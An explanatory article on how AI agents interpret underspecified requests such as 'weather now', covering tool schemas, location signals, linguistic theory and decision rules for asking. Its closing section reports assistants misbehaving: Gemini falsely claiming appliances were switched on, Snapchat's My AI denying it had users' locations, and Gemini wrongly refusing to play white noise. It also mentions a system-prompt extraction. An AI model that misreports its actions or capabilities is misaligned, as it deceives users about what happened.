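# Why AI agents misread simple requests such as "weather now", and how to test interpretation and tool choice

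## From a short request to a tool call and an answer

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and continue until it answers or stops. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a calendar, a payment service or a weather feed. They let the model look up facts that its training data cannot contain, like this afternoon's temperature, and take actions, like sending an email. People write to these agents in everyday language, which leaves out a lot. Someone who types "weather now" doesn't specify a place, unit or source, but expects a single correct answer.

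A friend standing in the same street could answer "weather now" by looking up, but an agent has only the text that the user and the surrounding software supply. It may report the weather in another city, repeat a reading from this morning, or ask which city the user means when the phone has already sent its position. These mistakes do little harm when the request is about the weather, but the agent follows the same steps when asked to move money or delete files. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to request $30 from a man named Daniel, but whose agent calls the tool that sends him money.

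### The path of "weather now"

The work starts before the user types. The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the assistant, writes a system prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The operator also supplies a list of tools. Each has a tool schema, which consists of a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the model knows the tool only through that schema. A small one for weather could look like this:

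```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current conditions at one place.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Town and country, such as Lisbon, Portugal"
      },
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The "required" line makes the location a required argument, a value that every call must contain. The unit stays optional.

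According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API combines the tool schemas and the operator's instructions into a single system prompt. OpenAI's software similarly inserts the tool definitions into the system message, according to its *Function calling*. The user's words come after this, so the model receives one text, perhaps thousands of words long, in which the user's request, "weather now", makes up only two words.

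The model then writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the operator's program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, including web search. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools. The model never sees the code behind a tool, so if a weather service replaces an unknown village with the nearest town on its list, the model cannot detect the substitution unless the result names the town.

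Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, by default, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. "Weather now" easily matches a weather tool, but it also matches a web search. If the operator offers both, Claude has only the tool descriptions and the system prompt to guide its choice. The system prompt can also make Claude more or less likely to call a tool instead of replying directly. For operators who want more calls, Anthropic suggests a line such as "Always call a tool first before responding", but this is a poor fit for a request that may need a clarifying question first.

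An operator can use a setting to force a tool call. On the Claude models that accept this setting, the response begins with the call, with no text or reasoning before it, so the model cannot ask the user a question first. Anthropic says several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject the setting. OpenAI still documents an equivalent.

### A required field with no known value

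Suppose the model has chosen the weather tool, but nothing in its input names a place. The agent can ask the user, look up the place with another tool, or guess. A lookup is a call that gathers facts without changing anything. The best option depends on how likely a guess is to be right and how much trouble a mistake or an interruption would cause.

A model that leaves the location out of a tool call only postpones choosing one, because the operator's program can return an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses this error as an example. Claude retries the call "with the missing information filled in", making two or three corrected attempts before it apologises to the user. Retrying is sensible if the user gave the location and the model failed to copy it, but if nobody gave one, the error pushes the model towards inventing it.

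OpenAI's strict mode prevents the empty field earlier, because it guarantees that a call fits the schema. The operator must also mark every field as required and let optional fields accept null. But a schema like the one above constrains only the form of the location, so "New York, NY" is valid even if the user is in Mombasa.

Anthropic warns in its current documentation that Claude, given a weather tool with a required location and the question "What's the weather?", might call the tool for New York, in Fahrenheit. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it. Claude Sonnet, the cheaper model, might ask, especially when prompted to think first, but it might also infer a value. Anthropic gives no rate for this behaviour. The same example appears in its *Tool use examples*, which dates from the Claude 3 models of 2024, with nearly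 the same comparison between Opus and Sonnet. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 guesses a missing location.

In the 2024 example, neither the user nor the operator mentioned New York, and the only city in the schema is San Francisco, which is there to illustrate the format. She et al. call this kind of error parameter-level misalignment, in which the agent chooses the right tool but fills in a value that nobody can trace to the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results.

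In another example from the 2024 documentation, a user asks for the weather "where I am". Claude first calls a location tool, which takes no arguments and estimates the user's location from their internet address. The tool returns San Francisco, which Claude then passes to the weather tool. Anthropic cautioned that if a prompt told Claude to make all its calls at once, the model would probably guess any argument that depended on a result it did not yet have.

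Operators can also supply the missing location themselves. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. A phone app that has the user's position could offer a weather tool with no location argument and insert the coordinates in code. This works for "weather now", but the tool can't handle "weather in Oslo" unless it also accepts an optional location.

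### Where a place can come from

A context signal is information outside the request that helps an agent interpret it. An agent can get a location from several such signals, but any of them can be missing, stale or wrong.

Earlier messages, if there are any, are the nearest source of a missing location. If the user asked about trains to Leeds ten minutes ago, "weather now" may well mean the weather in Leeds, or it may mean the weather at the platform where the user is waiting. Google's help page on location in search describes the same kind of carry-over: after a search for coffee shops in Chelsea, a search for nail salons may bring up salons in Chelsea.

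A saved home or work address lasts longer. Google uses one from the user's account when it estimates that the user is probably there, and it lists the same addresses among the sources for its assistant, Gemini. If the user moves house, the saved address stays wrong until someone edits it, and even a correct address doesn't help when the user is on holiday.

The device's own position is usually the most precise signal. Google explains in its account of location data that Android phones combine satellite positioning with Wi-Fi, mobile networks and motion sensors. But the user has to allow access, and ChatGPT's device location sharing is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The position can also be out of date. Because a browser can take a long time to find its location, Google may reuse the position from the person's last visit, which it keeps in a cookie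 that expires after six hours, and the person may have travelled far in that time.

Without permission for any of this, a service can still estimate a place from the connection's internet address (IP address). In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four widely used databases of such estimates against 37,302 observations with known coordinates in 175 countries. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks, which is close enough for most weather requests, but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The databases assign one location to a whole block of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks covered places more than 100 km apart. Most of the mobile observations came from school connections, largely in poorer countries, so the mobile figures may not apply to a phone in Chicago. Errors also varied by region, exceeding 100 km for 9 to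 20% of observations in Europe and 66 to 72% in Africa. The databases gave the wrong country for under 1% of observations, though two listed satellite users in Fiji as being in the United States. A VPN, which routes a connection through another location, can also shift the estimate.

The last common source is memory of past conversations. When ChatGPT turns a question into a search query, it may use a saved memory, such as a city the user once mentioned. Google can keep the general area from which someone asked about the weather and use it to estimate the location of a later request; it deletes that record after 30 days. Memories go out of date without notice. In one scenario from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user gives Seattle as home and in a later chat mentions connecting the utilities at a new Portland apartment, without ever retracting Seattle. The best model in that study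 answered 55.2% of its 1,200 questions correctly. The questions covered 400 such conflicts, on many everyday topics besides location.

The operator's settings are another source, which users seldom see. Anthropic lets an operator attach a city, region, country and time zone to its web search tool. If an operator sets no location, the software may supply one. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, davidg707 reported that when web search is on and no location is set, models receive a statement that the user is in the United States. Someone replied that this was expected and advised developers to provide the location themselves. Such a default is arguably worse than no location, because the model cannot distinguish it from the user's actual location.

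### What "now" depends on

To answer "weather now", an agent needs a recent reading as well as the correct place. A language model has no clock, so it can judge how recent a reading is only if its input includes the date and time. DuckDuckGo, for example, passes the date, the user's time zone and the preferred units to the models behind its chat service, Duck.ai. To work out whether a reading stamped 09:00 local time is ten minutes or six hours old, an agent also needs the current hour. It can't infer the place from the time zone, because the zone named after Los Angeles covers both San Diego and Seattle.

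Freshness also depends on what the tool returns. A web search may return a page from yesterday, and OpenAI warns users that search results can be out of date. A dedicated weather tool may return very little. In Anthropic's sample exchange, the entire result is "15 degrees", with no unit, place or time of observation. The model has to take the unit from its own call and assume that the reading is recent. The 2024 documentation accidentally shows how this can go wrong. In one version of the code, Claude's call specifies Celsius, but the sample result is "65 degrees". In Celsius, that would be hotter than any air temperature on record, so a person would see at once that it must be Fahrenheit.

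### Missing details and double meanings

"Weather now" doesn't name a place, while "weather in Portland now" could mean Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two problems. In semantic ambiguity, as with Portland, a request has several valid readings, each of which could lead to a complete answer. In underspecification, the request lacks critical information, and nobody can fulfil it without getting that information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible value for the answer, and defines its degree, *k*, as the smallest number of further facts that would always settle it. If the time is already known, *k* is 1 for "weather now" because only the place is missing.

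She and her colleagues distinguish ambiguity, which belongs to the words, from underspecification, which arises between the request and its context. A request can therefore be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. For example, "weather now" may be enough on a phone that shares its location, but in a text window with no other context, the agent also needs a place. A request is underspecified if it leaves more than one possible action open even after the agent has taken the available context into account. By that definition, "weather in Portland now" is also underspecified if nothing in the context points to Oregon or Maine.

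Studies use these terms differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent tasks with details blurred or removed, uses "underspecification" for both cases but tests "ambiguous" and "missing" versions separately. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking whether the researchers blurred details or removed them. The gap can also affect different steps between the request and the answer. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) shortens "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?", which leaves the right tool as obvious as before but removes the location it needs as an argument.

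### Five points of failure

She and colleagues sort errors into interpretation, tool and parameters. They use only these three categories because their check runs before the tool does. Two more things can go wrong after the tool returns a result. An early error can also go undetected through every later step. If the agent guesses that the user means New York, the tool returns a real reading for New York, which the agent may then report accurately. So it helps to examine each possible point of failure separately.

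1. Reading the request. The agent takes "weather now" as a request for the week's forecast, or fails to register that the answer depends on a place.
2. Choosing the tool. It searches the web and finds an old page although a weather tool is available, or it answers with no call at all.
3. Filling the arguments. It writes "New York" with no grounds for it. The opposite fault is over-asking, where the agent asks for a place that the request or context already settles.
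4. Reading the result. It takes 65 degrees Fahrenheit for Celsius, or overlooks that the service returned a different town.
5. Writing the answer. It adds rain that the tool never reported, or it leaves out the place. "12 degrees and cloudy" hides a wrong guess. "12 degrees and cloudy in New York" is a stated assumption, an answer that shows which reading the agent took, and a user in Mombasa can correct it at once.

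## What theory says about unstated details and when to ask

People often leave the place out of remarks about the weather, and philosophers of language have long debated how listeners supply it. Their debate helps explain what "weather now" leaves out, but it doesn't settle when an agent may act on its best guess and when it should ask. Two kinds of rule address that choice. One sets conditions that an agent must meet before it acts, and the other weighs the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a mistake.

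### The place in "It is raining"

A speaker who says "It is raining" normally means that rain is falling in a particular place, although the sentence doesn't name one. John Perry discussed this sentence in 1986, with Palo Alto, California, as the place. As Elbourne explains in *Weather predicates, binding, and radical contextualism* (2020), Perry treated raining as a relation between a time and a location. The speaker's claim therefore contains a location that no word in the sentence stands for, which philosophers call an unarticulated constituent. An answer to "weather now" also depends on a location, since "12 degrees and cloudy" can be true in Leeds and false in Lisbon.

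Jason Stanley argued in 2000 that the unstated location is part of the sentence's grammar. The principle behind this view, quoted in Zeman (2011), is that if context affects whether a sentence is true, and no pronoun or pointing word such as "here" accounts for the effect, the sentence must contain an unpronounced variable, a slot that the context fills. Stanley's evidence was that the location can vary with other words in the sentence. In "Wherever Anna travels, it rains", the rain falls in a different place on each trip, which makes sense if "rains" has a slot for a place and "wherever" controls it.

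François Recanati held that hearers add a location only when the conversation requires one. His counterexample, which Martí reproduces in *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* (2006), is set in a territory where rain has become rare and important. Rain detectors throughout the territory ring a single bell in a monitoring room, where a light on a board shows which one was triggered. After weeks of drought, a weatherman in the next room hears the bell and shouts "It's raining!" He has no particular place in mind, and his shout is true if it is raining anywhere in the territory. If the grammar required a specific place, the shout should sound incomplete. Several authors tried to reconcile the case with a built-in location, and Recanati replied to them in *It Is Raining (Somewhere)* (2007).

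Cappelen and Lepore (2005) went further in *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*. They argued that the sentence means only that it is raining at a certain time, with no location, and that listeners look for a location because they care where it is raining.

An agent can answer well without settling this dispute, because on every account the location in an ordinary "weather now" comes from outside the words. But the dispute does bear on whether an agent should always look for a single place. A tool schema with a required location builds in Stanley's view of sentences about rain, that there is always a slot to fill. That works for someone deciding whether to take a coat, but not for the manager of forty outdoor markets who asks "any rain now?" and, like the weatherman, wants to know about rain at any of them. An agent that picks one market to fill the field has misread the request, even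 if it reports that market's weather accurately.

Elbourne's own proposal is the most useful for someone designing an agent. He treats the unspoken part as a description, "the location occupied by x", where x can be the speaker, the hearer or a town that someone has just mentioned. He supports this with cases in which no single place gives the right meaning. For example, Tom, Dick and Harry look out of their windows in Trondheim, Dubrovnik and Hamburg and see sunshine, and someone reports that none of them believed it was raining. The report means that none of them believed it was raining where he was, not that none of them believed it was raining in Dubrovnik or in the whole of Europe.

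This description separates two mistakes that look alike in an answer. An agent can choose the wrong x, as when a user waiting for a train to Leeds wants the weather on the platform and gets the weather in Leeds. It can also choose the right x, the user, but have the wrong location for them because a saved address is out of date. A current position from the phone fixes the second mistake but not the first, because the agent would still interpret the question as being about Leeds.

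### What a listener may take for granted

Requests also rest on unstated assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions. "What's the weather at the hotel?" presupposes that there is one hotel the user could mean. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that a missing presupposition seldom causes trouble because listeners add it when a remark needs it, "provided that nobody objects". He called this accommodation. The conversational score adjusts, within limits, to make what people say acceptable, whereas in baseball a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

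Lewis also said that a phrase such as "the hotel" or "the cat" refers to the most salient of several candidates, the one that stands out most at that point in the conversation. In his example, a cat named Bruce is dashing about the room, so "the cat" at first means Bruce. As the conversation turns to Albert, a cat in New Zealand, Albert becomes more salient and "the cat" can come to mean him. Places become salient in the same way, so earlier messages about Leeds can affect what "weather now" means.

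But Lewis set aside cases where two things are equally salient. Robert Stalnaker took up a related problem in 2002, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026). In his account, accommodation fails if the hearer can't tell which of several things the speaker means. "Weather in Portland now" is an example if nothing favours Oregon or Maine.

Lewis's rule of accommodation also depends on a real chance to object. If an answer doesn't show the agent's guess about the place, the user's silence is no evidence that the guess was right. Stating the guess gives the user a chance to object.

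### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues turned these ideas into a standard for when an agent may act. Their running example is a request to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which rests on the claim that exactly one reservation fits that name. The agent may cancel only if each claim behind the act meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for instance because a search that lists every match returned a single reservation.
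- The user has answered. The agent raised the doubt, and the user chose a reservation or explicitly told it to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has disclosed the doubt while the user can still undo the act. It cancels one reservation, mentions that another also matches, and the airline allows the user to reverse the cancellation.

In symbols, every claim φ must satisfy σ ⊆ φ, φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D. Here σ is the set of situations that could have produced everything the agent has observed, and φ is the set of situations in which the claim is true, so σ ⊆ φ means that the claim holds in every situation the evidence still allows. Q contains the claims the agent asked the user about, V contains those the user then either decided in favour of the act or let pass, and D contains those the agent disclosed in time.

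Agency law has a similar standard. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement, under which a human agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

An agent that answers "weather now" with "18 degrees in Lisbon" assumes that the user means their own surroundings and that they are in Lisbon. The evidence seldom settles either assumption conclusively. The phone's location may be hours old, and even if it is current, the user may mean the town where their parents live. If the standard didn't allow the agent to state its assumption and answer, the agent would have to ask almost every time. An answer that names Lisbon meets the standard because a user who meant somewhere else can correct it and has lost only a few seconds.

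Whether a claim counts as seen depends on what the tool returns. If a place search returns only its first match, the agent sees one Portland whether the database holds one or five, so it can't tell whether there are others. With such a tool, an agent about to do something irreversible would have to ask every time, even about a place with a unique name. If the search returns every match, or one match and the total count, the agent can act when there is one match and ask when there are more.

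### The same user at home and travelling

Even a careful agent cannot avoid some mistakes without asking the user. For example, a user who lives in Leeds might type "weather now" into an assistant that has their saved address but no access to their current location. The assistant cannot tell whether the user is at home or in Lisbon. Even the time zone does not help, because Britain and mainland Portugal keep the same time.

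The agent starts from identical text in both versions, so the chance of each first move, whether reading something, asking the user or answering, is the same in both. If it reads the saved address, it gets Leeds in both versions, so the text and the chances for the next move are still the same. This holds at every step until the agent first asks a question or answers. The agent is therefore exactly as likely to answer without asking when the user is in Lisbon as when they are at home.

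Zhao and colleagues prove this for any agent and any two situations in which everything the agent may read has the same probabilities. Their experiments show the same pattern. When a search returned only the first match and gave no sign of others, even the newest models acted about as often when two records matched as when only one did.

The result means that making an agent ask more often prevents some errors but adds needless questions. Suppose that 85 of every 100 such requests come from people at home and 15 from people who are travelling. An agent that always answers for the saved address gets 15 wrong. If a developer makes it ask in 40% of cases, it gets only 9 wrong, but it also asks 34 needless questions of people at home. No wording in the system prompt can make it ask travellers more often than people at home. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any added check that reads only the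 same material, whether a prompt line or a second model reviewing the first, reduces acting by the same amount in both situations.

A new signal lets the agent behave differently in the two situations only to the extent that the signal itself differs between them. Suppose the agent can now estimate the user's location from their internet address. At home the estimate is always Leeds. In Lisbon it is Lisbon 80% of the time and Leeds the other 20%, when the user connects through their employer's network. The rate at which the agent answers without asking a question can now differ by up to 80 percentage points between the two situations. In general, the largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the situations, which is the most that the probability of any set of observations can differ between them.

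The bound applies only if both users type the same words. Travelling users may well name a place more often, in which case the wording is evidence of whether a user is travelling. The bound also stops applying once the agent asks a question, because the two users would answer differently.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

The look-or-ask standard doesn't account for how likely a mistake is. An agent that is 99.9% sure which reservation to cancel must still look or ask if a second one might fit. An older approach does use probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

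Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when unwanted)

Doing nothing and asking have equations of the same form. Each option's equation is a straight line when plotted against p, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of p. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one. This typically produces two thresholds, so LookOut does nothing when p is low, asks when p is in the middle range, and acts when p is high.

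Someone who types "weather now" certainly wants something, so doing nothing drops out, and p becomes the probability that the agent's best reading is right. It is simpler to count costs than utilities. A silent answer costs nothing if it is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × cost of error. A question costs the same either way, assuming that the user replies and the agent then gets it right. So the agent should ask rather than answer silently when

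(1 − p) × cost of error > cost of asking.

The left side is the average loss that the user's reply would prevent. Decision theorists developed this idea, called the value of information, in the 1960s.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent guesses the right place with probability p = 0.85, and that a silent error carries a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 1. Answering silently has an average penalty of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so asking is better. But the agent can also answer and name the place. If an error then carries a penalty of only 2, because the user notices it and types the right town, the average penalty falls to 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, less than a third of the penalty for asking. The benefit of a question depends on the best alternative, and once the agent names the place, asking can prevent an average penalty of at most 0.3.

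Now suppose the user asks the agent to pay Daniel, and the contact list contains two Daniels. The probability p that the agent picks the right one is again 0.85, but a payment to the wrong person carries a loss of 100 and nobody can reverse it. Telling the user afterwards which Daniel got the money doesn't reduce the loss. The table also includes a lookup, such as checking the phone's position or past payments, which adds a loss of 0.1 and raises p to 0.98.

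| Choice | "Weather now" | Irreversible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Ask first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Act and name the reading | 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Look first, then act and name the reading | 0.1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.14 | 0.1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.1 |

For the weather request, the agent should look up the place and name it in the answer. For the payment, it should ask, even if a lookup has made it 98% sure. The break-even probability is 1 − (penalty for asking ÷ penalty for an error), which is 0.5 for a weather answer that names the place, 0.9 for one that doesn't, and 0.99 for the payment. If the bank held each payment for ten minutes and let the user cancel it, the penalty for a disclosed error might be only 5. Paying and naming the recipient would then have an expected penalty of 0.75, less than the penalty for asking. This agrees with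 Zhao and colleagues' condition that disclosure counts only while the user can undo the action.

When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent can likewise answer "weather in Portland now" by giving the weather for both Portlands, labeled by state. Reading two short lines takes the user less time than answering a question and waiting again.

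### Whose costs, and how good is the probability?

The rule needs accurate inputs, because small changes in them can reverse the result. If the loss from a silent error is 5 instead of 10, staying silent about the place has an expected loss of 0.75 and is better than asking. If the loss from a question is 0.2, perhaps because the user only has to tap one of two buttons, asking is better than naming the place.

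Horvitz noted that the harm done by a mistake depends on the situation. An unwanted interruption is worse for someone absorbed in another task, while a rushed user loses more when the program fails to help. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could set their own or choose the two thresholds directly. An operator who writes "always call a tool first" into a system prompt is in effect setting a threshold for every user and every request. Operators may also give too much weight to questions that visibly annoy customers and too little to wrong answers that nobody notices or complains about. Mistakes can also harm people other than the user. If an agent cancels the other Sophia Silva's flight, she suffers most of the harm, though she took no part in the conversation. For acts that affect other people, this is a good reason to prefer the look-or-ask standard, which doesn't require estimating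 how much a mistake would harm anyone.

The probability needs as much scrutiny. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that it correctly reads 85% of the requests to which it assigns 0.85. LookOut took its estimate from a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier then kept learning from what each user did. A general-purpose agent faces requests of every kind, and a confident tone or a stated percentage doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. They need to be checked against requests with known answers.

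For the weather, a poor estimate does little harm. If the agent thinks it has a 0.85 probability of being right and the true probability is 0.6, naming the place has an expected loss of 0.8, which is still less than the loss from asking. For the payment, an agent that estimates 0.995 will go ahead, and if the true probability is 0.95, its expected loss is 5, compared with 1 for asking. High probabilities are also the hardest to check. In 100 test payments, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake on average and one that is right 97% of the time makes three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

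A perfectly calibrated agent can still fail a whole group of users. The agent that sees only the saved address in Leeds could report 0.85 confidence for every request and be right 85% of the time, yet its guess would be wrong for every traveller. To fix this, the agent needs another signal about where the user is, or it needs to name the place in its answer.

Both approaches also assume that the agent has noticed the gap. The standard starts from a list of the claims behind a request, and the cost rule starts from a set of possible readings. An agent that doesn't notice that "weather now" depends on a place has in effect set p to 1, so neither approach will make it stop to ask.

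### How developers define what the user wants

The costs and probabilities all refer to the "right" reading, so they depend on what makes a reading right. The companies that train the models give their own answers. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must interpret specific instructions and also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement on matters the instructions don't cover.

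Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. On this approach, a remembered home town is evidence about what "weather now" means, but a newer message about a move can outweigh it. Users direct the model's work within limits that developers set, and developers work within OpenAI's boundaries. A developer can therefore narrow the possible readings in advance, for instance by having a ski resort's assistant treat every weather request as being about the slopes.

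Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they help little with difficult cases. A saved address in Leeds combined with an internet address in Lisbon would be a harder example, because the two conflict and either could be misleading.

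Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, separates a person's immediate request from the goal behind it and from the unstated standards a good answer should meet. For "weather now", the request is for current conditions, the goal may be to decide whether to cycle to work, and one unstated standard is a familiar temperature unit. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible reading, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude has to judge when a request is ambiguous enough to ask about, so an operator who wants Claude to ask before every payment should write that into the system prompt.

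## Reports and records from assistants in everyday use

Developers' documents describe how an assistant should treat a vague request. Evidence of what happens in practice comes from complaints by users and reviewers and from studies of logs. A complaint can describe one fault in detail, but it seldom includes the trace (the record of messages, tool calls and results), so the fault usually has several possible explanations. Logs cover far more requests but rarely show what the user meant.

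### Weather for the wrong place

On Google's smart speakers, "weather now" shouldn't require a guess about location. According to Google's *Get weather and forecast information*, users enter a device address in the Google Home app, and a question that names no place gets the weather at that address. The rule covers both Gemini for Home, Google's newer voice assistant, and the older Google Assistant. It suits a speaker that stays in one place, and it makes errors easy to identify, because an answer to such a question is wrong if it gives the weather for anywhere else.

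*I hate Gemini on my Home Devices soooooo much!*, a post on Google's community forum, describes how Gemini gave a user in Clearwater, Florida, the weather for other places day after day. The user, CinderWater, got the temperature for somewhere they had been a week earlier. Checking the home address and location permissions didn't help, and later answers were for places 300 or 500 miles away. When CinderWater told the assistant it was in Clearwater, it replied that it would remember, but two hours later it was wrong again.

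The assistant probably passed the wrong location to its weather tool, which would make this a failure in filling arguments, one of the five points at which a request can fail. The place was a week out of date, which suggests that the location came from an old position on the user's phone. A wrong saved address is less likely because the user had checked it, but a server fault could have attached another location to the account. The wrong location alone doesn't explain why the assistant reported sun and 80 degrees at nine one evening, when it was dark and 65. The sun sets only about half an hour later five hundred miles to the west, so the assistant probably also used an old reading or a daytime forecast.

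Another forum user, stumble444, described the opposite problem in *Google Home devices can no longer answer "what is the weather"*. For months, a Nest Mini speaker couldn't answer "what's the weather" but had no trouble with "what's the weather in New York". So the speaker could reach the weather service and read out a result, but it failed to supply the place when the user left it out. Speech recognition is an unlikely cause, because the activity log showed the correct command. The speaker also gave the right answer when asked where the user lived. The user had set up several homes in the app, which may have given the software more than one address to choose from, but nobody in the discussion followed this up. Updating the apps and completing the address fixed the same fault on the user's phone but not on the speaker.

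The replies in that discussion attribute the problem to Google Assistant, so a missing place can also cause failures in software that predates Gemini. Getting no answer was a nuisance for the user, but it was at least obvious. CinderWater noticed the wrong answers because they were so far off, and an error of 30 miles might have gone unnoticed.

The Rabbit R1, a handheld voice assistant released in 2024, didn't let users set their location by hand. Digital Trends' *I spent four days with the AI gadget of the future* (2024) describes how a reviewer in Michigan first got the right forecast, then one for Edmonds, Washington, the same afternoon. The device went back to Michigan, then switched to Houston the next day. The reviewer suspected the satellite positioning, which often didn't work, but estimating location from the internet address could also cause such jumps between cities. The clock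 ran on Pacific Time, which fits Edmonds but not Houston, so the clock and the forecast probably took their location from different sources.

The R1 also got the day wrong. On 25 April the reviewer asked for the next day's weather, but the device read out a forecast for 27 April while its screen showed the one for 25 April. A position error cannot explain the wrong dates. The speech and the display may have used separate weather results, or the software may have misread the dates in a single result.

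In an older case, Snapchat's My AI chatbot had access to users' locations but said it didn't. Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* that a developer, David An, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which included the user's city and local time. When he asked whether it knew his location, it replied that it had no access and invited him to share it. Other users posted screenshots in which it made the same denial and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's, and the reporters reproduced similar exchanges.

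The location had evidently reached the system, so the failure here was in the answer. Kahn and Robison suspected that Snap had told the chatbot to deny having the location. But the instruction An published only tells it not to mention the location unless it is particularly relevant. The model may have learned the denial in training, from conversations in which a chatbot really had no location. Whatever the cause, an assistant that wrongly treats the location as unavailable will ask for it needlessly.

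### Wrong songs and false reports of success

Google Home's Broadcast feature plays a spoken message on the other speakers in the house. In July 2026 it stopped working for some users because Gemini answered the messages itself. Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026) gives an example in which a user says "Time for dinner" and Gemini replies "I don't eat". The reply fits the words, so speech recognition had worked. The assistant either misread the message as conversation or no longer had a working broadcast tool to call. Broadcast had worked until a few days earlier, and Google acknowledged a bug, so a software change was probably the cause. If an update removes a tool or alters its description, a model that used to choose correctly may reply conversationally instead.

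Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes a complaint from that January that Gemini refused to play white noise and claimed it could only broadcast messages. After some encouragement from the user, Gemini played it. The tool had apparently been available all along, and the assistant was wrong about what it could do.

In November, a user asked for the song "Yellow Submarine" by the Beatles, and Gemini said it was playing an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) collects similar cases. A request for Lana Del Rey produced a song with her name in its title, and a request for "Planet Caravan" by Black Sabbath produced an album called "Black Sabbath" by Ryan Adams.

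Speech recognition probably worked in these cases too, since the requested words appear in the results. Some part of the system seems to have treated an artist's name as a title. The model may have done this when it filled in the music tool's arguments, or it may have called the tool correctly and received a badly ranked list of matches. Most of the complaints arrived within 24 hours, which points to a server change, although one user had reported a similar problem almost a month earlier. Google had tried to improve this feature in an August update, which Morgan (2026) covers in *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*. The assistant did name the album, which let the user notice the error before the music started.

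False reports of success are harder to notice. In September 2026, dozens of people with smartwatches complained that Gemini said it had switched on a light or an air conditioner when nothing had happened. According to Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026), Gemini had no such trouble on phones and speakers. The assistant therefore probably understood the requests, and the fault arose somewhere between the watch and the appliance. That doesn't explain the false reports. The tool may have returned "done" when it had failed, and the model repeated it, or the model may have announced success without any such result. Only a trace could show which of these happened.

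Google said that it had fixed the watches. Horne (2026) reported in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that Gemini soon began refusing smart home commands in some cars, with the explanation that it couldn't carry them out through Google Maps while driving. A refusal is less of a problem than a false report of success, because the driver knows that the air conditioning at home is still off. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* gives one reviewer's estimate, for a single home, that about a quarter of commands to turn on the lights did nothing. Gemini often reported success when this happened.

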